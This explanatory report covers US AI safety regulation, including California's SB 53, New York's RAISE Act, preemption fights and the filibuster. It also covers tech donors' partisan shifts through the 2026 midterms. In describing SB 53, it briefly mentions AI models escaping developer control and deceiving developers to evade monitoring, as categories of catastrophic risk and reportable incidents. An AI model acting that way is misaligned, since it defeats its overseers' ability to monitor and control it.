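# How the Tech Industry's Movement Between the Parties Affects AI Safety Regulation in the United States

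## What AI safety regulation is and how American politics decides it

AI safety regulation means binding rules intended to prevent severe harm from the most capable artificial intelligence models, such as required testing or the power to halt a model that turns out to be dangerous. The United States has little of it so far. California enacted the first such state law in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since followed. Congress has not yet passed one.

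The people who build and finance AI give money to the elected politicians who write AI safety rules. From about 2021, a visible part of the American technology elite moved from the Democrats towards the Republicans. Some began to move back after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. How much these shifts matter for safety depends partly on what the rules would require of companies and partly on how many separate people must approve a rule before it takes effect.

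### Frontier models and what the rules ask of developers

A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable AI models of its day. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes it as a large, general-purpose system that learns from vast datasets and serves many applications. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on frontier models.

A law has to define precisely which models it covers. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as one whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses ability instead of computing power. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models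 count, based on classified tests of hacking skill. Computing power is easy to measure in advance but is only a rough guide to danger, so a small model that is good at breaking into networks could meet the federal test but not California's.

SB 53 also defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes a biased hiring tool, however much harm it does over the years.

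Testing is the most familiar demand. Before release, the developer or an outside group tries to find out whether a model can, say, guide a novice through making a pathogen. California requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it looks for dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them. The developer must then follow that framework and summarize the results when it releases a model. The state does not require specific tests or set a passing score.

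California and New York require AI developers to report safety incidents. A developer in California has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. New York's deadline is 72 hours, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Representative Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, proposes that developers also report near misses.

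Illinois was the first state to require AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditors check whether a company has followed its own published standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). A company that promises little is therefore less likely to fail its audit.

Approval is a stronger instrument because it lets a public authority keep a model off the market or order its developer to withdraw it. Senate negotiators were working on such a power in September 2026, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Trahan wants the government to be able to pause a model whose developer has failed to deal with a catastrophic risk.

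Liability rules are enforced through the courts after harm has occurred. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would let federal and state attorneys general and private parties sue developers over defective design or failure to warn, according to the National Law Review. New York's narrower version allows only the state's attorney general to sue, over missed reports or false statements, and caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

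Most state laws enacted so far produce information, in the form of frameworks, test summaries, incident reports and audit findings. That information can embarrass a company or lead to a tougher law, but it does not by itself stop the company from releasing a model.

### Data centers, children and jobs

Politicians often discuss safety rules together with data centers, child protection and jobs, but a government could regulate all three and still have no rule against a model that helps someone build a weapon. Fights over data centers concern land, water, electricity bills and noise, and local governments settle many of them. Child-protection laws deal with issues such as sexual imagery and chatbots that talk to minors. Rules about jobs would address layoffs, retraining or the use of AI in hiring.

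The number of state AI laws is a poor measure of safety regulation. In 2024, forty-one states passed 107 laws directly about AI, according to a count by New York University's Center on Tech Policy cited in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025). Twenty-two states acted against AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery, and seventeen against undisclosed or misleading AI in political advertising. Only Colorado put broad duties on developers, and its law concerned discrimination in decisions such as lending and hiring.

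Local votes to limit data centers are weak evidence of public support for AI safety rules such as annual audits, because voters may be objecting to a noisy building nearby. Trahan points out that voters in ten states decided more than 40 local measures on data centers in November 2026 and chose limits in all but one case. Trahan takes these results as part of a public demand for rules on AI, but is the co-author of a federal safety bill and has an interest in that reading.

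Still, the categories overlap. Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), told White House advisers to draft a federal bill that would not override state laws on child safety and data centers. Bullock (2025) observes in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that "child safety" is broad and poorly defined, and that legislators could rewrite many disputed state laws to fit it.

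### Congress, the executive branch and the states

Congress can pass laws that bind every AI developer in the country. It can also create an agency, fund it and give it the power to compel developers to comply. Its statutes stay in force until a later Congress changes them or a court strikes them down.

The president and the federal agencies can act faster, but their authority is more limited and their decisions are easier to reverse. An executive order is an instruction to agencies. It can bind private companies only where an existing statute supplies the authority, and the next president can cancel it. President Biden's order on AI safety lasted less than fifteen months before President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift since then from safety, meaning making models act on human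 values, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks.

Trump's June 2026 order invites developers to give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it imposes no licensing requirement. Just Security, an online law journal, argued that the administration had no lawful way to go further unless an existing statute allowed it or Congress passed a new one.

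However, the administration soon required Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to suspend access to a new model with advanced hacking abilities. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on use by foreigners. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the voluntary program was in practice an involuntary licensing regime. That may fairly describe the pressure on companies, but an intervention in a single case differs from a rule because developers cannot look up beforehand what they have to do. Axios' *AI+ Government* called this pattern "shadow AI policy."

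State legislatures have made most of the rules. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024, then convened an expert group whose work informed SB 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers sell the same model everywhere, so a rule in one large state can change what they do across the country.

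### What preemption does

Federal law can preempt, or override, state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law supreme when the two conflict. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* distinguishes express preemption, where a federal statute or regulation explicitly overrides state law, from implied preemption, where courts infer the override from the statute's structure and purpose.

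A federal law can override state law as a floor or as a ceiling, and the difference matters a great deal for safety rules. ChangeLab Solutions gives the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor, because states may adopt stricter standards than the federal one but not weaker ones. Under a ceiling, states may not exceed the federal standard. California's law would survive a weak federal floor, but a weak federal ceiling would override any stronger provisions in it. A moratorium suspends the states' authority for a period without replacing their laws, as the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, explains.

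A president generally cannot preempt state laws by executive order, and Bullock noted that the December 2025 order did not claim to. It directed the Justice Department to sue states and told federal agencies to look for grants they could withhold. Bullock expected most of the lawsuits to fail and thought the threat of losing grants was more likely to change what states do, especially in Republican states that need the money.

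Supporters of preemption object to the cost and confusion of many different rules. The order describes "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that is especially burdensome for start-ups. Opponents answer that a technology changing this fast calls for experiments, which states can run. After comparing AI with earlier technologies, Fu and Phillips-Robins find little case for overriding state law across the board. But they think the argument for federal rules is strongest for safety rules, which govern how models are developed, because model development is a single national market and federal agencies have the relevant security expertise.

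Past cases also suggest when Congress preempts state laws. Carmakers at first treated California's emissions limits of the 1960s as a local peculiarity. Once New York and Pennsylvania began to consider similar limits, the industry asked for a national standard, and in 1967 Congress overrode the states' rules while letting California seek a waiver. Congress has usually supplied a federal rule in exchange for the state laws it removes, usually with votes from both parties. Jung (2026), writing for the free-market group TechFreedom in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, also expects that preemption of AI laws will take a bipartisan compromise. One attempt, a House draft from June 2026, would have suspended state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

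### Sixty votes and a signature

A bill needs only a simple majority to pass the Senate, but senators can prevent the vote by prolonging debate, a tactic known as the filibuster. To end debate through a procedure called cloture, sixteen senators must file a motion. The Senate normally votes on the motion on the second day of session after that, and three-fifths of all senators, normally 60, must agree. Most bills face a possible filibuster on the motion to take them up and another on the bill itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*. The Senate lowered the threshold to three-fifths in 1975, according to Brookings' *What is the Senate filibuster, and what would it take to eliminate it*.

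Forty-one senators can use the filibuster to block a safety law, or a law that only cancels the states' safety rules. A budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, but its contents must concern the budget. Republicans tried to pass a ban on state AI laws through reconciliation in 2025, but the Senate removed the ban from the bill.

A bill that passes both chambers goes to the president, who can sign it, veto it, or let it become law unsigned after ten days. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto (Congressional Research Service, *Regular Vetoes and Pocket Vetoes*, 2019), which takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so any safety law from the Congress that convenes in January 2027 will need either his acceptance or a two-thirds majority in each chamber, drawn from both parties. Supporters can improve a measure's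 odds by attaching it to a bill the president wants, such as the annual defense bill.

### The legal forms of political money

The simplest form of political giving is a direct contribution from a person to a candidate's campaign. Federal law caps the amount, and campaigns disclose the names of all but small donors.

A corporation may not give its own funds to a federal candidate. It can set up a political action committee, or PAC, which collects voluntary donations, mostly from executives, other employees and shareholders, and gives limited sums to candidates. These sums are small for technology companies, which use them mainly to maintain access to politicians.

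A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, including money from a company's treasury. It may not give to candidates or coordinate with them, so it mostly buys its own advertising. It must also disclose its donors. Nonprofits are the least visible channel for political money. A "social welfare" group can campaign on issues and, within limits, on elections, and it generally doesn't have to name its donors to the public. If it gives to a super PAC, the public record shows the nonprofit's name but may not show who funded the nonprofit.

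Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy official, told NPR that Silicon Valley's political money used to come mainly from individual executives and company PACs. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) reports that by 2026 AI money was also flowing through larger channels, such as super PACs and nonprofits. The piece is an NPR report and discloses that Anthropic financially supports NPR. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were the main funders of Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants national rules and opposes policies it believes would stifle innovation. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit on the opposing side. The public knows about that gift because Anthropic announced it. Companies pay separately for lobbying, which aims to persuade officials already in office. OpenAI, Meta,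 Alphabet and Nvidia together spent $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025.

### Chronology, 2023–2026

- October 30, 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI.
- September 29, 2024: Governor Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047.
- January 20, 2025: President Trump rescinds Biden's order.
- July 1, 2025: The Senate strips a ten-year ban on state AI laws from the Republican budget bill.
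- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, the first state law on frontier AI safety.
- December 11, 2025: Trump orders federal agencies to act against state AI laws.
- June 2, 2026: Trump orders a voluntary framework for government access to frontier models before release.
- July 6, 2026: Illinois becomes the third state with a frontier safety law and the first to require yearly independent audits.
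- November 3, 2026: Democrats win majorities in the House and the Senate.

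## What partisan realignment means, and how far the tech industry has realigned

Partisan realignment is a lasting change in which party a group supports. Political scientists first used the term for voters and for elections such as the one in 1932, after which large parts of the electorate supported a different party for decades. An industry realigns when its owners, executives and employees come to favor a different party and keep favoring it even when that brings them no advantage.

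By that standard, the American tech industry has not realigned. Some of its richest owners and investors moved to the Republicans, and one of them, Elon Musk, has outspent everyone else. Most employees still give to Democrats, and most Silicon Valley voters still support them. The companies mostly try to stay on good terms with whoever is in power.

### Three things that resemble realignment

Access-seeking means giving money or support to whoever holds power in order to be heard. Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft each gave $1 million to President Trump's inaugural committee (Minkin, 2025, *Big Tech Cozies Up to New Administration After Spending Record Sums*). Inaugural donations come too late to affect the election, so they are weak evidence of which party the donor prefers.

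A few rich people may also sincerely switch parties while the rest of their industry stays where it was. Their switch can greatly affect elections through super PACs, but it is weak evidence of what others in the industry believe.

Finally, donors may switch parties because the parties' positions have changed. Someone who has always favored free trade, immigration and light regulation may switch without changing their views if their party stops supporting that combination.

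The best way to tell whether a donor has converted to a party or is only seeking access is to watch what the donor does when that party loses. The November 2026 elections are only a partial test, because Republicans lost Congress but keep the White House until January 2029, so companies still have practical reasons to please them.

### Counting donors and counting dollars

Claims about "the industry" also depend on whether one counts donors or dollars. Suppose a thousand employees in an industry give $1,000 each, 800 of them to Democrats and 200 to Republicans. Democrats have 80% of the donors and 80% of the money. If one investor then gives $25 million to Republicans, Democrats still have about 80% of the donors (800 of 1,001) but only about 3% of the money ($800,000 of $26 million), even though nobody has changed which party they support.

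Headcount is the better measure for questions about the workforce, such as whether staff will object to their employer's politics, whom a company can recruit, and what the next generation of managers is likely to believe. Dollars matter more for elections, because the politics of the industry's programmers will do little to reassure a senator who expects $10 million of hostile advertising over an AI bill. Neither measure is much use for finding out what companies ask of the government, and lobbying records are a better guide to that.

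### Owners, investors and executives

The most thorough evidence on the politics of business leaders comes from *The Political Transformation of Corporate America, 2001–2022* (Steel, 2025). Steel, a law professor at Columbia, matched a database of company directors and executives with public records of political donations, which yielded 97,469 donors at 9,005 American companies. Each donor has a left–right score based on which politicians and groups they gave to, with lower scores being more liberal. The method assumes that people mostly give to politicians who share their views, so executives who fund the same candidates get similar scores. The most common score is about −0.9 among liberal chief executives and about 1.1 among conservative ones.

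The average for all these leaders fell from 0.29 in 2001 to −0.05 in 2022, or from modestly conservative to roughly the center. The change equals 42% of the 2001 standard deviation. According to a later article by Steel for ProMarket, conservatives fell from about half of the sample to 35%, while liberals rose from about a quarter to 45%. Technology moved considerably to the left, whereas energy stayed conservative. Most chief executives were still conservative in 2022, but senior managers leaned strongly liberal.

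Few of these people had changed their views. To separate changes in individuals' views from changes in who held the jobs, Steel fitted a model in which a person's score in a given year is the sum of a constant for that person and an effect that everyone shares in that year. The model's predicted average fell by 0.36 points between 2001 and 2022 with the people who actually held the jobs, but by only 0.05 with the 2001 mix of people. The arrival of more liberal leaders therefore accounts for 0.31 points, or about 86% of the shift. The database came to cover more senior managers over time, which could have skewed this estimate, but its coverage of directors stayed fairly stable, and the same calculation for directors alone gives 84%.

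That result is a reason to be cautious about the move to the right since 2021. If an elite changes mainly because new people replace old ones, a few famous converts are a poor guide to where it is going. Steel extended the data through 2024, partly to address speculation based on converts such as the investor Marc Andreessen, and found that the leftward movement had leveled off but not reversed.

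However, the study is weakest on the people in question. It covers the 4,000 largest companies by revenue in each year, which must leave out most start-ups and venture capital partnerships. The main scores treat a person's ideology as fixed, so a donor who gave to Democrats for fifteen years and then to Trump has a single score in between. Steel finds much the same overall picture using scores that can change from one election to the next, but these still count every person once, so Musk would hardly affect the average.

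The average dollar that corporate leaders donate goes to recipients on the right, even though the average leader no longer leans right. Steel finds that this skew in dollars grew around 2012 and has persisted. The finding covers all industries together, so it does not establish that tech money as a whole leans right.

*Where Silicon Valley is spending its millions in political donations, charted* (Brice and Rapp, 2024) added up the personal donations of dozens of prominent Silicon Valley figures from 2020 to September 2024. The two largest donors, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, were Democrats who had each given more than $55 million. The conservative venture capitalists Peter Thiel, Andreessen and Ben Horowitz came next. The count excluded donations made through companies and nonprofits, as well as any made in the last weeks of the 2024 campaign.

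Musk spent about $290 million on that election, more than twice what Hoffman and Moskovitz together had given in four years. In the 2026 cycle he gave $515 million by CNBC's count (Porter, *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk's Election Failure Revealed*, 2026) or $486 million by Bloomberg's (Political Wire, *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs*, 2026).

The gap probably comes from money that is not in federal records. *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) gives $445.6 million, based on federal filings up to October 14. *'I've done enough'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the New York Times, which also counted state filings, had reached $474 million by November 2. Musk's last federal filing added about $41 million. Adding that to the federal count gives Bloomberg's total, and adding it to the wider count gives CNBC's. *Elon Musk donó más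 de 500 millones de dólares en las elecciones* (14ymedio, 2026) notes that his super PAC returned $20.3 million after the election, which lowers the wider count to about $495 million.

### Company PACs and lobbying

Companies are much less partisan than their best-known owners. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave no money directly to candidates in the four years that Brice and Rapp examined. He donated through the company's PAC, which they call roughly nonpartisan. Steel finds that company boards also usually average out near the political center, though individual directors are often clearly liberal or conservative. Firms may choose directors partly to have connections in both parties.

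Tech companies' spending on lobbying has risen sharply. The large tech companies that Minkin tracked spent $61.5 million in 2024 and employed one lobbyist for every two members of Congress. In 2025 the top tech and AI companies spent more than $100 million for the first time, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Meta spent $26.3 million, more than any other company in any industry. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use, spent $4.9 million, seven times as much as the year before. The 2024 and 2025 totals cover different lists of companies, so they show only roughly how much spending grew. They also don't measure party allegiance. They reflect how much the companies wanted from Washington, and the companies would probably have wanted a good deal from a Democratic administration too.

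A company's conduct under pressure can also give a false impression of its politics. Steel gives the example of the law firm Paul Weiss, which most observers had regarded as left-leaning. After Trump issued an executive order in 2025 that threatened its business, the firm quickly settled, promising free legal work for causes the administration favored and an end to its diversity policies. The settlement did not reflect the partners' politics.

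Within tech, company money favored Republicans most plainly in cryptocurrency, although even there the pattern is mixed. Crypto companies supplied $189 million, or 37% of the corporate money in the 2026 elections, according to Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026). They gave $56.2 million to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that backs Trump, but more, $82.6 million, to Fairshake, a super PAC that supports crypto-friendly candidates of either party. Public Citizen campaigns against corporate election spending, but the figures come from federal filings.

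### Employees and the sector's donations

Tech companies, executives and employees gave more than $87 million to federal campaigns in 2020, over twice as much as in 2016, and strongly favored Democrats, according to The Markup (2020). Most of the money came from individuals. Democrats received 77% of employee donations at Facebook and Amazon, 84% at Apple and 88% at Google.

The 2024 presidential election looked similar on this measure, despite the well-known converts. About 80% of that cycle's donations from the communications and electronics sector went to Democrats, with a similar ratio at Google and Microsoft, according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Try to Halt Silicon Valley's Swing to the Right* (2025). Workers at Meta, Alphabet and Apple also overwhelmingly backed Democratic candidates that year, according to the Benton Institute's *Silicon Valley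 workers learn to worry about their politics*.

The 80% figure is good evidence about the many people who give ordinary, capped donations, but poor evidence about the few who give the most. The Journal's number probably comes from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money and has a category called "communications and electronics". According to the notes to OpenSecrets' *Interest Groups*, its party percentages cover only contributions to candidates and parties. Donations to super PACs count towards a sector's total but not its partisan split, so most of Musk's spending in 2024 had no effect on the 80%. The category is also broader than Silicon Valley, since it includes film studios, publishers and telephone companies.

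Published totals for 2026 cover narrower groups of donors. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries*, a running tally of money from the crypto and AI industries, lists more than $423 million to 960 federal recipients. It assigns $183.3 million of that, or 43%, to Trump, which must include gifts to groups that support him because direct contributions are capped. Another $130.2 million went to Fairshake and $75.1 million to the AI super PAC Leading the Future. The tally covers the two industries with the most at stake in current federal policy, and large donors dominate it, so its Republican lean should not be read as a fall from the 80% Democratic share in 2024.

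Musk's $515 million in the 2026 cycle is almost six times the $87 million that The Markup counted from the entire sector in 2020. Even if all of that $87 million had gone to Democrats, adding Musk's sum would have cut their share to about 14%.

### Voters in Silicon Valley

Santa Clara County, which contains most of Silicon Valley, voted 68% to 28% for Kamala Harris over Trump in 2024, a swing of 8 percentage points towards Trump (Riccardi, 2025, *Even as tech bosses swing to the right*). California as a whole swung by the same amount, so the county result doesn't show a separate movement among people in tech. The county vote is a rough measure, because it includes people who work outside tech. But the local Republican party's executive director, who had an incentive to claim converts, told Riccardi that few of its new members came from the tech industry.

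Riccardi also describes a widening gap between the valley's leaders and its workers. When Google employees demonstrated against Trump's immigration policy in his first term, the company's co-founder and chief executive joined them. No tech executives were visible at a protest in San Jose in April 2025, and one organizer, a tech worker, would not give a full name for fear of Trump's supporters. "It's a handful of people who've gotten the attention," said Lenny Siegel, a former mayor of Mountain View and a liberal activist.

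### Andreessen, Zuckerberg, Conway and Musk

Marc Andreessen comes closest to a clear conversion. He endorsed Hillary Clinton in 2016 and Trump in 2024, and Brice and Rapp place him and his partner Horowitz at the head of the large venture capitalists, with a conservative lean. He endorsed Trump before the outcome of the election was known, which an investor who only wanted access would have had less reason to do. Yet his stated reasons mainly concern how Democrats treated start-ups, crypto and AI. He could move back if those policies changed, so it is too early to call even this switch lasting.

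Zuckerberg fits access-seeking much better, because each step he and Meta took followed a change in who could hurt or help the company. In 2020 he gave money to local election offices, which angered Trump, and in the summer of 2024 Trump threatened him with prison. Riccardi dates Zuckerberg's praise for Trump to after that threat. Zuckerberg then helped host a reception for Republican donors at the inauguration. A photograph in MPR News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026) shows him still beside Trump outside the White House on September 29, 2026. About a month later, as a Democratic victory became likely, Meta parted with Joel Kaplan, the Republican who had managed its relations with the administration.

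Ron Conway, an early investor in Google and a longtime Democratic donor, did not move to the Republicans. In October 2025 he resigned from the board of Salesforce's charitable foundation after the company's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said that Trump should send the National Guard to San Francisco. Conway belongs in the count because reporters write more about investors who change sides than about those who don't, so a list built from headlines will overstate the shift.

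Musk is harder to classify. Mesa recalls that in May 2025 he said he would do "a lot less" political spending. *How Elon Musk Learned to Love Political Spending Again* (de Guzman, 2026) reports that he then gave $276 million between July and early October 2026. More than $200 million of his money went into the Texas Senate race, where the Republican, Ken Paxton, lost to James Talarico. Later in November Musk said he felt "pretty foolish" about the sums and "I'm not MAGA." Porter reports 44 losses among the 106 candidates Musk backed.

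Musk has spent roughly $800 million over two elections, more than anyone needs to spend to be heard, so access-seeking alone does not explain his spending. He does have large government contracts and an obvious interest in which party runs congressional investigations. So far he has regretted how much he spent and how little he got for it, but he has not said that he backed the wrong party.

### How the Democrats turned against the industry

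Democrats and some tech leaders were moving away from each other. Michael Scherer wrote in The Atlantic in October 2026 that a "sudden Democratic revulsion toward Big Tech" had defined the midterm campaign and would probably continue into the next presidential race. Political Wire's *Democrats' Sudden Revulsion Toward Big Tech* (2026) quotes the article's central passages.

According to Scherer, Democrats had presented themselves for decades as the party of the digital future. Al Gore began this, and Barack Obama confirmed it in 2007 by announcing his campaign's technology commitments at Google's headquarters. In those years it was Republicans who complained about the power of tech companies, mainly because they thought social media firms censored conservatives. Scherer dates the reversal to Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, when some of the industry's richest men sat behind him.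 Trump's opposition to limits on AI then reinforced the reversal.

Some tech owners began moving to the right around 2021, so a change in Democrats' attitudes toward the industry that started in 2025 cannot have caused that move. The Journal passage in Political Wire points to an earlier cause, the Biden administration's efforts to regulate crypto and AI. More likely, regulation drove some donors away, those donors embraced Trump in public, and ordinary Democratic politicians and voters then came to see the industry as an opponent.

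Scherer may overstate how far the Democratic Party as a whole had turned against the industry. A month earlier, Winsor (2026), in *'Smart Republicans Are Terrified'*, found Democratic leaders strikingly reluctant to take on the industry and argued that they had done little to turn public anger into a platform, with the partial exception of data centers. The two accounts are consistent if candidates moved faster than leaders, who have to think about donations for the whole party. Republicans as well as Democrats attacked data centers and the AI industry's influence during the campaign, according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech Has Become the 'Ubiquitous Villain' of the 2026 Midterms* (2026).

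A change in the parties is easy to mistake for a change in the donors. Steel cites survey evidence that tech entrepreneurs tend to be liberal on social issues and redistribution but fairly conservative on regulation. An entrepreneur with those views fit easily into the Democratic Party of Gore and Obama. The same person now has to choose between a party that dislikes the industry and one whose social policies are unappealing, and may end up giving to Republicans, to a pro-industry committee, or to nobody. Steel also raises the opposite possibility, that a growing number of liberals in tech could pull the Democrats to the right on regulation, but the 2026 campaign went the other way.

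### Approaches to the Democrats around the 2026 election

By late October, before the election, tech and defense firms that had spent two years close to Trump were rushing to contact Democrats because they expected congressional investigations, according to Raw Story's *Panicked phone calls fly from Trump's corporate allies after 'cardinal sin'* (2026). After the election, some tech leaders were planning "a dramatic shift in strategy," according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Silicon Valley's Trump-Era Playbook Is Falling Apart* (2026).

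*Big Tech's Left Turn* (Passantino, 2026) collects the most visible examples, beginning with Kaplan's departure from Meta. The prediction market Kalshi dropped Donald Trump Jr. as an adviser. Alex Karp, chief executive of the data company Palantir, called himself "progressive" eight times in one interview and said he had always been a Democrat. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration, wrote on election night that keeping people in control of the future should ultimately constrain AI progress. Musk deleted a post urging people to vote Republican.

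Passantino treats all of these moves as attempts to gain political protection, which is plausible, though more so in some cases than in others. Kalshi said that Trump Jr.'s venture firm had invested in a competitor, but Passantino replies that the investment dated from August, well before the split. Altman's post may have been a gesture to Democrats or just a view about AI. Karp's claim to be a lifelong Democrat is hard to reconcile with his statement to CNBC in the spring that AI would reduce the power of "highly educated, often female voters, who vote mostly Democrat."

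The obvious motive is that Democrats take over the congressional committees in January 2027 and gain the power to compel documents and testimony. Senator Ed Markey joked that forests would have to be planted to supply paper for the subpoenas. Ten days after the election, Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons told Musk to preserve SpaceX's records about its satellite internet service in Ukraine.

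The moves on Passantino's list include no donations to Democrats and don't commit anyone to a policy. A change of adviser or a friendly interview requires little of a company and is easy to reverse. Donations to Democrats would be somewhat better evidence of realignment, but not conclusive. In These Times' *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms* points out that tech companies and executives already gave to both parties during the 2026 campaign. With Trump in the White House for two more years and Democrats in charge of the committees, a company that only wants access has good reason to court both parties.

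## Why an industry changes sides after hostile regulation

Friends and critics of the tech industry often say its owners moved to the right because the Biden administration threatened their businesses. Hostile regulation means actual or threatened regulation that an industry sees as aimed at its business model and not merely as a cost. In theory, it drives companies to organize politically and then side with whichever party promises relief.

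There is stronger evidence that companies organize politically after hostile regulation than that they take sides. A company can become more political without becoming more partisan, for example by hiring a lobbyist who meets with both parties. American companies did roughly this in the 1970s.

### Business mobilization in the 1970s

David Vogel's *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) is a standard history of how American companies built their political power. Waldman, reviewing the book, describes business three decades earlier as "sleepy" and reliant on old ties with a few powerful lawmakers. Labor unions had been its main opponents, but during the boom of the 1960s, environmental and consumer groups such as the Sierra Club and Ralph Nader's organizations became a bigger problem. These groups won a series of laws on car safety, pollution and dangerous products. Between 1970 and 1972, President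 Nixon and Congress created the Environmental Protection Agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration and the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

Many executives felt outmatched. New America's *America Is Not a Democracy* recounts how Lewis Powell, soon to be a Supreme Court justice, complained in 1971 that few groups had "as little influence in government as the American businessman." Chief executives then began working together in Washington, at first mostly to stop bills that would raise their costs.

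The political scientists Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson collected the best-known figures on this growth in *Winner-Take-All Politics* (2010). The number of corporations with public affairs offices in Washington rose from about 100 in 1968 to more than 500 in 1978. The number of companies with registered lobbyists there rose from 175 in 1971 to nearly 2,500 in 1982, and the number of corporate PACs rose from under 300 in 1976 to more than 1,200 by mid-1980.

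Regulation does not explain all of that growth. Changes to campaign finance law in the mid-1970s made it much easier for companies to run PACs, so the number of corporate PACs would probably have grown anyway. Imitation also played a part. Time's *The Swarming Lobbyists*, published in 1978, reported that Ford had gone from three representatives in Washington in the early 1960s to a staff of 40. It also reported that some small firms kept a lobby there mainly for prestige.

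The 1970s are weaker evidence that hostile regulation makes an industry change parties. A Republican president signed many of the new rules, so companies could hardly blame the Democrats alone. Business also won some of its biggest victories, including the defeat of a labor law reform by filibuster in 1978, while Democrats held the White House and both chambers of Congress. Corporate money moved toward the Republicans around 1980, but company PACs kept giving to the Democrats who ran the House.

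Companies also stayed politically organized after the threat had passed. By the early 1980s they had won tax cuts and rolled back regulation, and they could have saved money by lobbying less. Instead many of them expanded their lobbying, partly because their new lobbyists kept finding issues in Washington for them to care about, according to New America's *There Wasn't Always This Much Corporate Lobbying*. *Business of America Is Lobbying* (2012) treats this later growth as a puzzle, because new regulation explains only the growth of the 1970s. If tech follows the same path, its lobbyists and super PACs will remain even if Democrats drop every policy the industry disliked.

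Vogel's thesis is more about the economy than about anger. Kirkus Reviews summarizes it as the claim that corporations have the most political power when their economic power is under threat. Voters assume that business can afford new rules when the economy is strong, but worry about jobs when it is weak. On that view, a booming AI industry has less political power than its record lobbying budgets suggest, and a crash could make safety rules harder to pass.

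### Quiet politics

Public attention also affects whether business wins. "Business power goes down as political salience goes up," Culpepper (2010) wrote in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, the closing chapter of a book on corporate takeover rules in Europe and Japan. Salience is how much voters care about an issue. Takeover rules determine who can buy a company and who loses their job afterwards, but few voters follow them. Culpepper explains that politicians therefore gain little by learning the details or thwarting managers. Managers have the expertise and the lobbyists, so they usually get the rules they prefer. They have less influence over the rules on executive pay, because that issue makes people angry.

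Business can still win when the public is paying attention. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) cites popular votes in Switzerland, where business lost on executive pay and immigration but defeated an inheritance tax by arguing that it would kill small and medium-sized firms. Andreessen Horowitz took a similar approach when it named its 2024 political agenda after "Little Tech," meaning start-ups. Culpepper also thinks individual companies, especially the technology giants, have displaced the associations that used to speak for business as a whole. That makes it easier for a government to play companies off against each other.

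Culpepper's theory suggests why an industry might become more partisan, although it is about who wins and not which party a company supports. A company that works quietly needs access to regulators and committee staff, and it can build those relationships whichever party is in power. Once voters are angry, technical expertise counts for less, and the company needs politicians who will defend it in public. Tech became exposed to public anger during the 2010s. According to Krugman's *Why Big Tech Turned Against Democrats — and Democracy*, Americans who found technology companies more trustworthy than average outnumbered those who found them less so by three to one in 2011, but that advantage has since disappeared.

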